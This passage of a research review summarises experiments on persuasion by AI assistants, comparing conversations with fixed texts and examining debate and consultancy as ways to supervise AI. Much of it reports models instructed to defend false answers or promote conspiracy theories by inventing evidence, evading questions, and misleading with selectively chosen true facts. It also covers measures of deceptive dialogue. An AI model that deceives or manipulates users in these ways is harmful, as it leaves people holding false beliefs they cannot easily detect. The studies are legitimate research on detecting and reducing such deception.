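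Participants described their theory and rated how confident they were in it. About half then talked with Google's Gemini for at least five rounds, and these conversations lasted 6.9 minutes on average. The rest either read a fact sheet of 15 sourced points or debated with the AI whether cats or dogs make better companions.

| Fall in belief in the participant's own theory (points) | Trump, 2024 | Kirk, 2025 |
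|---|---|---|
| Conversation compared with unrelated chat | 6.95 | 7.48 |
| Conversation compared with fact sheet | 5.60 | 6.48 |
| Fact sheet compared with unrelated chat (by subtraction) | 1.35 | 1.00 |

The textbook passage had almost three quarters of the effect of the dialogue it was compared with, but the fact sheet had less than a fifth of the effect of its dialogue. The most likely reason is that the fact sheet listed what was known about the event, whereas the AI argued against the participant's theory. Someone who suspects a police cover-up can accept that a particular man fired from a particular roof without giving up that suspicion.

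Gemini could also draw on more information, because its instructions listed disproved rumours and open questions, and in the second experiment it could search the web. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, it relied less on evidence than AI had in conversations about older conspiracy theories. It more often urged caution while the facts were incomplete, asked people to reflect on their reasons and recommended credible sources. For instance, it pointed out that gaps in what officials had disclosed were not proof of a cover-up. A fixed text could make the same argument if it did more than list facts.

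Another result fits this explanation. When the researchers asked how much people trusted the official account of Kirk's killing, the conversation did 5.1 points better than the unrelated chat but only 2.2 points better than the fact sheet, and the second difference could be due to chance. The fact sheet seems to have worked better on this question than on others, perhaps because most of its facts were about the official account.

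More people also quit the conversations. In the 2024 experiment, 32 people left the conversation about the shooting before the final questions, while nobody left the fact sheet. If people who found the AI unconvincing were most likely to leave, the remaining participants would make the conversation look more effective than it was. The main analysis therefore counted everyone who left as unchanged. Under harsher assumptions, the conversation's advantage over the fact sheet was still statistically clear in 2025 but not in 2024.

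### What the comparisons left unequal

A conversation can differ from a fixed text in how much information it contains, how well it fits the participant, how long it takes and what the participant contributes. The participant's contribution differed in all five comparisons, because only people in conversations could respond to the arguments. The other three differences varied from one comparison to another.

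| Fixed text | Advantage of conversation | Information | Tailoring | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200-word message (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 2.9 and 3.6 points out of 100 | Probably more in conversation | Conversation could adapt to replies | About nine minutes against one |
| One paragraph per question (*Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*) | 0.8 percentage points, not significant | Short messages in both formats | Chatbot adapted its arguments and style | No limit on the chat |
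| Textbook passage (Corbett and Tangen) | 9.8 points out of 100 | Similar length, but no direct refutation in the passage | Only the dialogue used the person's reasons | Similar by design |
| Written explanation (Jaidka and colleagues) | 0.03 points on a scale from 1 to 5, not tested directly | Original caption and source in both | Chatbot responded to answers | Probably longer for the chatbot |
| Fact sheet (Costello, Rabb and colleagues) | 5.6 and 6.5 points out of 100 | Facts only, against facts and arguments | Only the conversation addressed the person's theory | About seven minutes of conversation |

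The gaps were clearest where the fixed text lacked arguments or information that the conversation could supply. This is only weak support for the view that content explains the gaps, because the experiments also differed in their topics, models and outcomes. For example, a misconception about the brain may be easier to change than an opinion about taxes.

The participant's contribution is the hardest factor to isolate. In the experiments on politics, misconceptions and assassinations, even people who later read a fixed text first had to explain their views in writing, so the advantage of conversation in those experiments can't come from putting a belief into words for the first time. The participant's remaining contribution is the effort of answering the AI's arguments, which people don't always make. One participant in India replied only "Yeah right" when the fact-checking chatbot asked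 why a photograph seemed to match its caption.

If extra information, tailoring and time can only increase a conversation's effect, each measured gap is an upper limit on what replying to the AI adds. Hackenburg's 2.94 points, for example, would include the effect of nine minutes of arguments as well as any benefit of replying. But extra arguments may also irritate people, as Walter suspected in the experiment on immigration, so the gap could be small even if replying has a real benefit.

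## Whether conversation helps people tell true answers from false ones

In most of these comparisons, the AI argued for only one side. Such comparisons can't show whether conversation helps people tell true answers from false ones, because conversation may make an assistant more convincing by the same amount whether it is right or wrong.

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments in which the assistant sometimes defended the true answer and sometimes a false one. Participants first answered 30 questions, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. The questions covered physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and many had counterintuitive answers. One question was which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forward (it also moves forward). Participants in the first experiment got 49% of the questions right, about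 the same as guessing.

Participants then received advice on five of the questions and answered those again. In the conversations, the participant wrote first and could continue for up to five minutes. The researchers told the model which answer to defend and allowed it to lie. They told participants that the advisor might not always be correct, but not that it had been told which answer to defend.

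The first four questions gave the assistant a track record. A helpful assistant always defended the correct answer, and an unhelpful one always defended the wrong answer. Each agreed with the participant's original answer on two questions and disagreed on the other two. On the fifth question, the assistant always disagreed, so the researchers could see how many participants switched to its answer.

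### A conversation against a one-line hint

The third experiment compared the two formats with 420 students. About half talked with the model GPT-4.5, and the others read a single line that gave the assistant's answer as the correct one, with no explanation. In each format, some students had a helpful assistant and others had an unhelpful one. Within each of these groups, some students learned the correct answer after each question and the rest got no feedback, which made eight groups of 39 to 61 people.

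For the fifth question, the researchers chose the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. That confidence averaged 95%, and the assistant always defended the wrong answer. It persuaded 42% of the students who talked with it and 17% of those who read the hint. About 3% would have switched by chance.

This result favours the view that conversation deepens false beliefs. But it can't show whether conversation helps people tell true answers from false ones, because nobody received a true answer to the fifth question. The first four questions included both true and false answers. The figures below cover students who got no feedback, on questions where the assistant disagreed with them. Students who accepted a true answer were therefore giving up a wrong one they had been fairly sure of.

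| First four questions, no feedback | Conversation | One-line hint |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the assistant's true answer | 81% | 25% |
| Accepted the assistant's false answer | 48% | 32% |
| Discernment (true minus false) | +33 points | −7 points |

Conversation improved discernment by 40 points but also raised false acceptance by 16 points. This real experiment shows the same pattern as the invented supplement data. In signal detection terms, *d′* is 0.93 for conversation and −0.21 for the hint, so students could tell true answers from false ones in conversation but not from the hint. The index *c* is −0.41 for conversation and 0.57 for the hint, so students were also much more willing to accept the assistant's answers in conversation, whether true or false.

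The result supports each of the rival views only in part. More students accepted a false answer in conversation than from a hint, the opposite of what we would expect if follow-up questions exposed false answers. But true answers gained 56 points and false ones 16, while the two should have gained about equally if conversation simply made everything more convincing.

Whether students ended up with more correct answers depends on how often the assistant was right when it disagreed with them. Call that share *r*. Each accepted true answer corrects a mistake, and each accepted false answer creates one, so the change in the share of correct answers is:

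conversation: 0.81*r* − 0.48(1 − *r*)

hint: 0.25*r* − 0.32(1 − *r*)

At these rates, conversation leaves people better off than ignoring the assistant if the assistant is right in more than 37% of disagreements. The hint is better than ignoring the assistant only above 56%. Conversation is better than the hint when the assistant is right in more than 22% of disagreements, as most assistants probably are on most subjects. But an assistant instructed to hide the failed supplement trials is wrong in every disagreement about whether the supplement works, so *r* is zero for that question and the hint does less harm than conversation.

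### How far the comparison can be trusted

The hint gave only the answer, without reasons, so it is a poor stand-in for the fixed answers that people read in most static designs. A conversation about the balloon included an explanation that the student could check for mistakes. A written paragraph with the same explanation might have raised acceptance of both true and false answers just as much, but no group in the experiment read one. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of exchanging messages from the effect of hearing an argument.

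The discernment result was also exploratory. Jones and colleagues registered their predictions about the fifth question in advance, but they examined the gap between true and false answers on the earlier questions afterwards. Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference between the formats, but researchers who look at many patterns after the fact will sometimes pick out a misleading one.

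Students could also have judged answers by the assistant's track record, because on the first four questions helpful assistants gave only true answers and unhelpful assistants gave only false ones. By the fourth question, a student might have rejected a false answer because the earlier ones had sounded wrong, without seeing anything wrong with this one.

The evidence is mixed. On the first question, before the assistant had a track record, students in the no-feedback conversations accepted 65% of true answers and 59% of false ones, a gap that could easily be chance. The gap grew over the next three questions, as it would if students were learning whether to trust their assistant. But on the fifth question, students with an unhelpful assistant accepted its false answer at least as often as students with a helpful one did (48% vs. 38%), which suggests they had not learned this. In the second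 experiment, which also gave no feedback, the gap was already 88% to 54% on the first question and did not grow.

Jones and colleagues avoided the problem by pooling all four experiments and using only the questions on which truth was independent of the record. These were every participant's first question and, in the experiments that varied whether the assistant was right, the fifth question as well. In 677 disagreements with an AI, participants accepted 81% of true answers and 71% of false ones. Discernment in conversation was about 10 points, less than a third of the 33 points in the third experiment.

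It also depended heavily on how sure people had been of their first answer. The researchers' statistical model gives these estimates:

| Confidence in the first answer | Accept a true answer | Accept a false answer | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | 1 point |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | 17 points |

Confident people who were right were harder to talk out of their answer, while confidence made much less difference to people who were wrong. People with little confidence accepted most answers, true or false. On the last question of the first experiment, participants were very unsure, and 82% accepted a false answer while 76% accepted a true one.

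That limits how much conversation can protect people in ordinary use, because people mostly ask an assistant about things they don't know. In these experiments, participants gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong. Someone who has never heard of the supplement is closer to the first row of the table than the second.

Some of the discernment may also have come from GPT-4.5 sometimes abandoning a false answer mid-conversation. It did this most often on a question about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10. The model had to argue that the jar was half full on day 5, when the correct answer is day 9, and it conceded in 54% of those conversations. Only 12 of the 677 disagreements involved a concession, but leaving them out narrows the gap between true and false answers to 8 points,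 just short of statistical significance. Removing them may understate the effect of conversation, since a student's good objection could be why the model conceded.

### A person in place of the model

The fourth experiment is a cleaner test of whether people can tell true answers from false ones in conversation, though it had no group that read a fixed answer. Its 263 decision-makers took advice from GPT-5 or from another participant, and the researchers randomized whether the advisor's fifth answer was true. They chose questions on which people's confidence had averaged 90%.

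Participants accepted 78% of GPT-5's true answers and 63% of its false ones. The 15-point gap fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.06). With human advisors, they accepted 65% of true answers and 33% of false ones, a clearly significant gap of 32 points. A direct test of whether people told true answers from false ones better with human advisors than with the model was inconclusive.

One reason may be that people argue badly for things they don't believe. Human advisors who had to defend a false answer persuaded 26% of their partners when they had first chosen a different answer, and 43% when they had also believed the false one. A model argues fluently for either side, so listeners don't get that clue. If this explanation is right, the older research on lying between people would lead us to overestimate how well conversation exposes a misleading assistant.

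### What feedback changed

Feedback had a large effect, but not always a helpful one. On the fifth question of the third experiment, where the assistant was always wrong, the share of students who accepted its answer was as follows:

| | After four true answers | After four false answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
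| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Feedback taught students how far to trust the assistant, but it didn't help them judge the next argument on its merits. Students who had learned that the assistant was always wrong mostly stopped believing it, while those who had learned that it was always right became easier to mislead. In conversation, feedback on a reliable assistant raised false acceptance from 38% to 67%. With about 50 people in each group, the margin of error on that 29-point difference is about 19 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

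Students were more likely to accept the assistant's answer when it had a good track record, whether the answer came as a hint or in a conversation, and the researchers found no clear difference in the size of the effect between the two. They suggest that students may have learned how well the assistant's answer predicted the correct one, which they could do without building any rapport.

Feedback was less effective when people had little confidence in their own answer. In the first experiment, 95% of participants accepted the fifth answer of an assistant that had been right four times, and 80% accepted it from one that had been right twice. After feedback revealed four mistakes in a row, 61% still accepted it, although participants had rated that assistant's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, the figures were 90%, 88% and 89%, respectively.

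It is odd that participants showed no learning without feedback, because students in the third experiment had resisted about half of the false answers on the earlier questions. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. If so, catching one misleading answer does little to protect a person from the next.

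People also trusted GPT-5 from the start. In the fourth experiment, they accepted 83% of its answers on the first question where it disagreed with them, compared with 50% for human advisors. After four correct answers, the rate for GPT-5 was 90%, which was not a significant increase. So a person's first conversation with a misleading assistant may be nearly as risky as a later one, and only evidence of its mistakes seems to reduce the risk. Such evidence is rare in ordinary life. For example, someone who takes the supplement and sleeps well that night can't tell whether the supplement helped.

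### Judges who could question the AI

An older experiment, unlike any of Jones's, let some people ask questions while others read an equally full set of arguments. Khan, Hughes and colleagues ran it for *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) to learn how people could supervise an AI that knows more than they do. They asked human judges to answer questions about science-fiction stories that the judges couldn't read. The AI models could read the stories and quote from them, and software marked which quotations were genuine.

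In a debate, two copies of GPT-4-Turbo defended opposing answers. In what the researchers called a consultancy, a single model defended one answer, which was wrong half the time. This makes it similar to a conversation with an assistant that may be misleading. Both formats ran for three rounds, with a limit of 900 words.

Each came in an interactive version, in which the judge could question the models between rounds, and a static version, in which the judge read a finished transcript. GPT-4-Turbo had asked the questions in the static consultancies, so the human judge was in nearly the same position as someone reading a yoked transcript whose original participant was a machine.

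Judges reached 88% accuracy with debates and 78% with consultancies, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers. Letting judges ask questions made no difference to accuracy in the debates. The researchers had expected it to help, because a judge could steer the debate towards whatever seemed most uncertain. They report no significant difference between the static and interactive consultancies either. The final test had 953 judgements, so a difference of a few percentage points could have gone unnoticed.

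A judge's questions may add little in a debate, because the opponent has a strong incentive to bring up the evidence that a misleading answer leaves out. Questions ought to matter more in a consultancy, which has no opponent. Khan and colleagues read every case in which a judge had chosen wrongly. In 74% of the wrong consultancy judgements, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant that was defending the wrong answer. The consultant quoted passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided those that refuted it, even when the judge asked. The judge then couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding the evidence or there was none to find.

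The supplement example has the same problem, with trials instead of a story. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in 2023 Michael and colleagues traced many errors in human consultancies to this cause. The judges were also better placed than an ordinary user, because the researchers had trained them and kept only the 21 best of 30, and because they knew that the consultant might be defending the wrong answer.

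One result suggests that persistent questioning can help. When GPT-4-Turbo acted as the judge, extending consultancies to as many as six rounds made consultants arguing for the wrong answer less persuasive. Khan and colleagues suspect that the judge became less deferential as it asked more questions. They did not test longer consultancies with human judges.

#### Later experiments with debaters and consultants

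In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used claims about COVID-19 instead of stories, so the judges had opinions on them. The 68 judges, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on the disease, could question either two GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o consultant over three rounds. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with the debaters and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with the consultant.

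Their data allow a second calculation of discernment in live conversation. When a consultant disagreed with the judge's first answer, it persuaded the judge in 74.7% of sessions if it was right and 50.7% if it was wrong. Discernment was therefore 24 percentage points, with a margin of error of at least 12. Unlike in Jones's third experiment, the consultant's answer was true or false at random, so its track record can't explain the gap.

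Even so, the conversations left these judges slightly less accurate. In the sessions where the consultant disagreed with them, their accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. The judges had usually been right at first, so the consultant was right in only 37% of the disagreements. Given how often they accepted its right and wrong answers, it would have had to be right in at least 40% of the disagreements for their accuracy to improve. People who are good at telling true answers from false ones can still become less accurate if they start out right more often than a misleading assistant.

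Wrong consultants misled judges with mainstream views most often, talking them out of a correct answer in 60.5% of sessions, compared with 39.1% for sceptical judges.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found much the same with newer models and unfamiliar scientific topics. Across their human experiments, with 507 participants in total, reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single consultant, accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

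People who read Carro's debates became more accurate even though they asked no questions. Along with Khan's result, this suggests that people benefit from hearing the opposing evidence and that it matters less whether they draw it out themselves, which fits the view that content matters more than format. A reader of the misleading supplement answer might therefore gain more from a second assistant arguing the other side than from a chance to question the first.

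### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) measured changes in the strength of a belief, whereas the experiments above used questions with answers that people could accept or reject. In four studies, 3,996 American adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. An AI then argued for or against the theory. Participants typically sent four or five messages before rating the theory again.

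The first study used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed, and the second used the standard version. In both, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. The third study required the standard version to use only accurate statements. The fourth used newer models with their usual safeguards and again allowed them to invent evidence.

| Change in belief (points) | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
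|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.7 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, accurate statements only | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two studies, the AI raised belief in conspiracy theories about as much as it lowered it. If arguing against a conspiracy theory counts as arguing for the truth, which is reasonable for most of these theories but not all, conversation did not help people tell true claims from false ones on average. Costello and colleagues recruited only undecided people, so this result matches Jones's finding for people with little confidence in their own answer.

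In the first study, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 8% of those who heard the case for it, a difference the averages don't show. The AI persuaded many people that a theory might have some merit, but it was better at getting people to abandon a theory altogether.

In the fourth study, the researchers also told GPT-5.2 to promote the conspiracy theory, but it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused to take part in another 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average. Testing only GPT-5.2 would have suggested that conversation with an AI can't spread conspiracy theories, though the other three models spread them readily.

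#### Misleading people with accurate statements

Requiring GPT-4o to be accurate cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by more than half, from an 11.9-point rise in belief to 4.6 points, and left its ability to refute them almost intact. In 14.8% of the conversations where GPT-4o was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't do so, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. Those conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. In the rest, GPT-4o argued for the theory, but with only 64% of its usual effect. Each change accounts for roughly half of the drop in its ability to promote the theories.

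The remaining effect matters most for misleading answers like the one about the supplement. GPT-4o could still raise belief by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Costello and colleagues also looked at the quarter of conspiracy-promoting conversations in each study whose claims were most accurate. In those conversations, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first study, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third, close to each study's average. Checking an assistant's statements one by one would therefore miss much of the harm.

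These studies had no static group, so they can't show whether a written case for the theory would have done as well as a conversation. The difference between the two directions, about 26 points in the first study, is reliable because the researchers assigned people to them at random. But the studies also had no untreated group, so it is less certain how much of the difference came from each direction. If belief in the first study would have fallen by 2 points without any conversation, the AI's true effects were +15.7 and −10.1, and it was better at promoting conspiracies than at refuting them. If belief would have risen by 2 points, the effects were +11.7 and −14.1, and the AI was better at refuting conspiracies.

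People's willingness to repeat a theory in public changed less evenly than their belief in it. In the fourth study, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. Hearing the case against the theory cut the proportion who would post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. Hearing the case for it raised that proportion by less than 9 points with Claude, Gemini or Grok, and none of those increases was statistically significant. A study that measured only what people would share would have missed most of the false belief these models caused.

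#### Correcting the belief afterwards

Everyone who had heard the case for a theory then learned that the AI might have used false information. They had a second conversation, in which GPT-4o went through the transcript of the first and rebutted each false claim. In the first two studies, this lowered belief by roughly 15 to 19 points, leaving people less convinced of the theory than at the start.

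A false belief that comes from a conversation isn't necessarily hard to remove. But the correction came within minutes, from an AI that had the full transcript and instructions to find the errors, and only after the researchers had admitted the deception. A person misled by an ordinary assistant gets none of this unless they seek it out. The correcting AI also had false claims to rebut. An assistant that misleads someone with true statements leaves fewer of those, so a correction would have to supply the missing context instead.

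## What people ask, and what the assistant replies

People could also get the missing context earlier, by asking the assistant that misled them during the same conversation. In the earlier formula, *q* was the share of misled people who ask the right question, and *h* was the share of those askers who get an honest correction. Transcripts from recent experiments give a rough idea of both.

### How often people question the assistant

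Jones and colleagues collected 3,563 conversations (21,475 messages) in their four experiments on reasoning questions. They first tested GPT-5.5 as a coder on 140 conversations, where it agreed with two human coders about as well as the two agreed with each other. They then had it label what happened in each conversation. Participants asked a probing question in half of the conversations and openly disagreed with the advisor in 31%.

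Half is a generous estimate of *q*. Besides requests for evidence and tests of the argument such as "what if...", the label covered simple requests for clarification such as "what do you mean?", which are unlikely to reveal what an answer leaves out. The instructions also told participants to think critically because the advisor might be wrong, which may have led them to ask more than usual.

People questioned the models somewhat more often than human advisors (51% vs. 42%) but disagreed with the models less often (29% vs. 39%). The difference may partly reflect who took part, because most conversations with a model involved students, while everyone who had a human advisor came from an online panel.

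People also write very little compared with the assistant. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, where an AI argued for or against conspiracy theories, participants wrote about 120 words in total. The AI wrote about seven times as much in the first study (about 820 words per conversation) and more than 20 times as much in the fourth, which used newer models (about 2,580 words). Even a participant who used all four or five of their short messages to ask questions could challenge only a few of the AI's claims.

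*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a search of participants' messages for explicit first-person disagreement. Most participants expressed none. However, the chats were short, and people can doubt a claim without saying so.

All of these conversations took place in a single session. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people over a month to see whether habits changed. In three sessions two weeks apart, participants judged whether news items were real or fake and discussed them with GPT-4o, which argued for the correct answer. Participants averaged nine exchanges per item, which was also the maximum, so the average reflects the system's limit more than people's curiosity.

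The researchers searched the transcripts for phrases such as "how do you know" and "are you sure", which they counted as questioning, and "that makes sense", which they counted as agreement.

| Share of participants' side of the conversation | First session | Two weeks later | Four weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning the AI | 12.8% | 17.7% | 15.6% |
| Agreeing with the AI | 20.9% | not given | 28.5% |
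| Independent thinking | 6.3% | 7.4% | 7.2% |

Rani and colleagues describe a gradual shift from questioning to uncritical acceptance, but participants questioned the AI slightly more at the end than at the start. The only statistically clear change in questioning was an increase between the first two sessions. Agreement did rise, but that isn't necessarily a bad sign. The researchers had removed the six news items that the AI misjudged, so participants who agreed with it more were agreeing with correct answers.

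More worryingly, when participants judged new items alone straight after a chat, their accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower in the last session than in the first, mostly because they missed more fakes. But no group did the same task without AI, so boredom or tiredness could explain some of the decline.

### Pushing back without testing the claim

A person can challenge an assistant without asking anything that would expose a misleading answer. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) gives examples from the public transcripts of DebunkBot, the chatbot in the 2024 experiment that Costello and colleagues followed up in *Just the Facts*. Resistance was especially important among participants most invested in their conspiracy theory, some of whom attacked the chatbot as naive or gullible. One wrote, "You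 interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker," and another wrote, "I can't argue with a computer."

Wardle and her co-authors chose these quotations to illustrate resistance, so the quotations can't be used to estimate how common it was. They do show why a count of challenges can overstate how closely people examine the evidence. Neither message includes a question about a particular claim, and a chatbot could reply to both without adding a fact.

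A warning can also make people argue more. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) studied 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Participants discussed their view for three rounds with GPT-4.1, which had instructions to argue for the economists' view and to stay truthful.

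Before the chat, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed. The strongest version added a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party. On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points among people who saw no warning and by 0.86 points among those who saw the strongest one. The strongest warning therefore reduced the AI's effect by 28%, with an interval from 16% to 40%.

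To find out how people had resisted, the researchers had another model compare pairs of transcripts and pick the one in which the participant was more argumentative or more dismissive. People who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, and there was little sign that they ignored the AI or gave up. They held on to more of the misconception because the AI they were resisting was truthful.

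The transparency study found that a warning without any political content also worked. Telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect by 6.7 points out of 100, compared with telling them only that it was an AI. About a fifth of those who saw the disclosure didn't recall it correctly. After adjusting for this, the estimated reduction was 8.6 points.

Both warnings made people harder to persuade, but neither result shows that people became better at telling true answers from false ones. In signal detection terms, a warning may raise *c*, the reluctance to accept any claim, without changing *d′*, which measures that ability. That would still help someone whose assistant hides the failed supplement trials, but it would harm someone whose assistant reports all six trials.

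Some people also seem to resist persuasion without a warning. In the first three of Jones's experiments, participants who scored higher on a questionnaire about enjoying effortful thinking were harder to persuade, by about 4 percentage points per standard deviation. It's unclear from the questionnaire whether they asked better questions or just thought harder about the replies.

### What the models did under challenge

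In the same transcripts, a model that Jones and colleagues had told to defend a false answer abandoned it in 8.0% of conversations. It did so in 11.0% of conversations with participants who had disagreed with the answer beforehand, but in only 2.6% of those with participants who had already believed it and so most needed a correction.

These percentages include participants who asked nothing, so they correspond roughly to *q* × *h*, the share of people who both ask and get an honest correction. In the earlier invented example, that share was about twice as high, at 15%. About a fifth of the concessions came in the model's first message, before the participant could follow up, so follow-up questions can account for a concession in only about 6% of the conversations about false answers.

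Concessions became more common as a session went on, rising from 1.9% of conversations about false answers on the first question to 13.3% on the fifth. The researchers suggest that models may follow their instructions less reliably as earlier messages accumulate, though persistent questioning could also be the reason. In the third experiment, the fifth question also always paired a false answer with a student who was right and very confident.

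The newer model, GPT-5, didn't concede in any of its 702 conversations, while GPT-4.5 conceded in 4.6% of its conversations about false answers to the same questions. The researchers think GPT-5 probably follows instructions more strictly. If so, a more capable assistant could be harder to expose when it's instructed to mislead, even if it makes fewer mistakes of its own.

Models that didn't concede a false answer usually made up support for it, with at least one false statement in 94% of these conversations and misleading statements in 68%. They were also more likely than models defending a true answer to open with phrases like "I get why you'd think that, but...", which grant that the participant has a point without necessarily answering the objection.

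Only 51 of the 3,563 conversations contained misleading statements without any false ones, so these advisors rarely relied on selective truth alone, unlike the assistant in the supplement example. This is unsurprising because the researchers had explicitly allowed the models to make things up. The figure is uncertain because the human coders often disagreed about which statements were misleading, much more than about which were false. If trained coders with a full transcript struggle to recognise misleading statements, someone in the middle of a chat will probably notice few of them.

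Some models also invented support for correct answers. One question asked whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if both were the same size. GPT-5 argued for the correct answer but repeatedly said Mount Everest would be about 0.15 millimetres tall at that scale, instead of 0.04. Someone who checked that number might wrongly conclude that the whole answer was false.

The opposite failure, giving up a correct answer under pressure, happened in only one of 1,467 conversations. But these models had instructions to defend that answer. An ordinary assistant can change its answer and may tend to agree with the user, so it may give up correct answers more often.

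The instructions also limit what the concession rates show about everyday use. A model that gives a false answer by mistake has no instruction to defend it and may correct itself as soon as someone asks. Models instructed to mislead can also differ greatly in how far they comply. GPT-5.2, for example, argued against most of the conspiracy theories it was supposed to promote. The results apply best when an operator wants an assistant to mislead and the model complies.

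Participants also had trouble telling mistakes from deception. In Jones's first experiment, people whose advisor had been wrong on all of the first four questions recognised that it was often incorrect. They rated possible reasons from 1 to 7, giving honest error 5.7 and instructions to mislead 5.9. Someone who suspects an honest error may ask the same assistant to check its answer, which won't help if the assistant is trying to mislead them.

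Longer conversations were no more or less persuasive in these experiments, but this doesn't show that questions are useless, because people choose how much to ask.

### Measuring the belief a conversation leaves

Counting an assistant's false statements can miss the harm done by omissions and evasions. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, propose a measure called belief misalignment, which looks at what the listener believes instead. They calculate it as follows:

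1. They list several facts that matter to the listener and mark each one true (1) or false (0). For a house on sale, the facts might be that it is big and that it has a garage.
2. Before the speaker says anything, a language model estimates which of these statements the listener believes, again using 1 and 0.
3. Two other models play the speaker and the listener. After each of the speaker's replies, the listener's beliefs are estimated again.
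4. They subtract the number of false beliefs at the start from the number at the end and divide by the number of replies.

belief misalignment = (false beliefs at the end − false beliefs at the start) ÷ number of replies

The score is positive if the listener ended up further from the truth and negative if they ended up closer. In one example, a buyer wrongly thinks a house has a garage and a basement. The seller honestly says it has neither, and the buyer drops both beliefs. Over three updates, the score is (0 − 2) ÷ 3 = −0.67.

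A conversation about a laptop shows why measuring a customer's beliefs can work better than counting false statements. The customer wants a touchscreen, a light machine and a long battery life, and the laptop has none of them. When the agent praises its "responsive panel", the customer asks whether that means a touchscreen. The agent replies that the laptop has "a streamlined interface that supports a fluid workflow". The customer ends up believing the laptop has all three features, although a model that checked each reply for deception found no deception.

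Abdulhai and colleagues give two more examples, one of omission and one of hedging. In the first, a charity worker avoids mentioning that the charity has not yet helped 100 children and lacks a dedicated team. When asked about past successes, the worker talks about the $50,000 the charity has raised. In the second, a patient asks a nutritionist whether giving up carbohydrates would boost their energy. In this invented scenario it would, but the nutritionist says it could cause a short-term loss of energy and might help later. Both conversations scored zero on counts of deceptive or false statements.

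| Example | False beliefs at the start | False beliefs at the end | Updates | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest house seller | 2 | 0 | 3 | −0.67 |
| Charity worker who omits weaknesses | 2 | 4 | 8 | 0.25 |
| Nutritionist who hedges | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0.33 |

But the published belief estimates suggest that omission and hedging did not produce these scores. Before the conversation began, the donor believed that the charity had a dedicated team and had helped 100 children, so neither false belief adds to the score. The score became positive only at the last update, when the model estimated that the donor had stopped believing in the charity's planned community kitchen and started to believe that its running costs were high. Both changes are implausible, because the worker had promoted the kitchen throughout the conversation.

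The nutrition example has a similar problem. The patient's estimated belief about carbohydrates changed after the first reply, which was about protein, but the hedged statement came three replies later. The other new false belief was that exercise doesn't boost energy, although the nutritionist had called exercise one of the most effective ways to boost it. The hedging might well have misled a real patient, but these estimates don't show that it did.

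Belief misalignment matches human impressions fairly well. Twenty people rated how deceptive 60 of the conversations were, and their ratings correlated with belief misalignment at 0.79, compared with 0.61 for the count of false statements. But the conversations were between models, so the ratings show how deceptive they looked to an outsider. A person who took part might have come away with different beliefs.

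The average scores are also hard to interpret. Abdulhai and colleagues rescaled them to run from 0 to 1, and models not told to deceive averaged about 0.42 in the house task. Before rescaling, most scores in that task lay between −1 and 0.5. If the researchers stretched this range evenly, a score of 0.67 would mean no change, and 0.42 would mean buyers typically ended up closer to the truth. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, were also much weaker than current ones.

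The formula divides the number of false beliefs by the number of replies, which can make a conversation look less harmful than a fixed answer when it is more so. Suppose a fixed answer creates two false beliefs and a ten-reply conversation creates four. The fixed answer scores 2 and the conversation scores 0.4, although the conversation did twice as much harm. To compare the two formats, researchers should use the total number of false beliefs instead. They should also ask real participants what they believe and subtract the change in a control group's beliefs.

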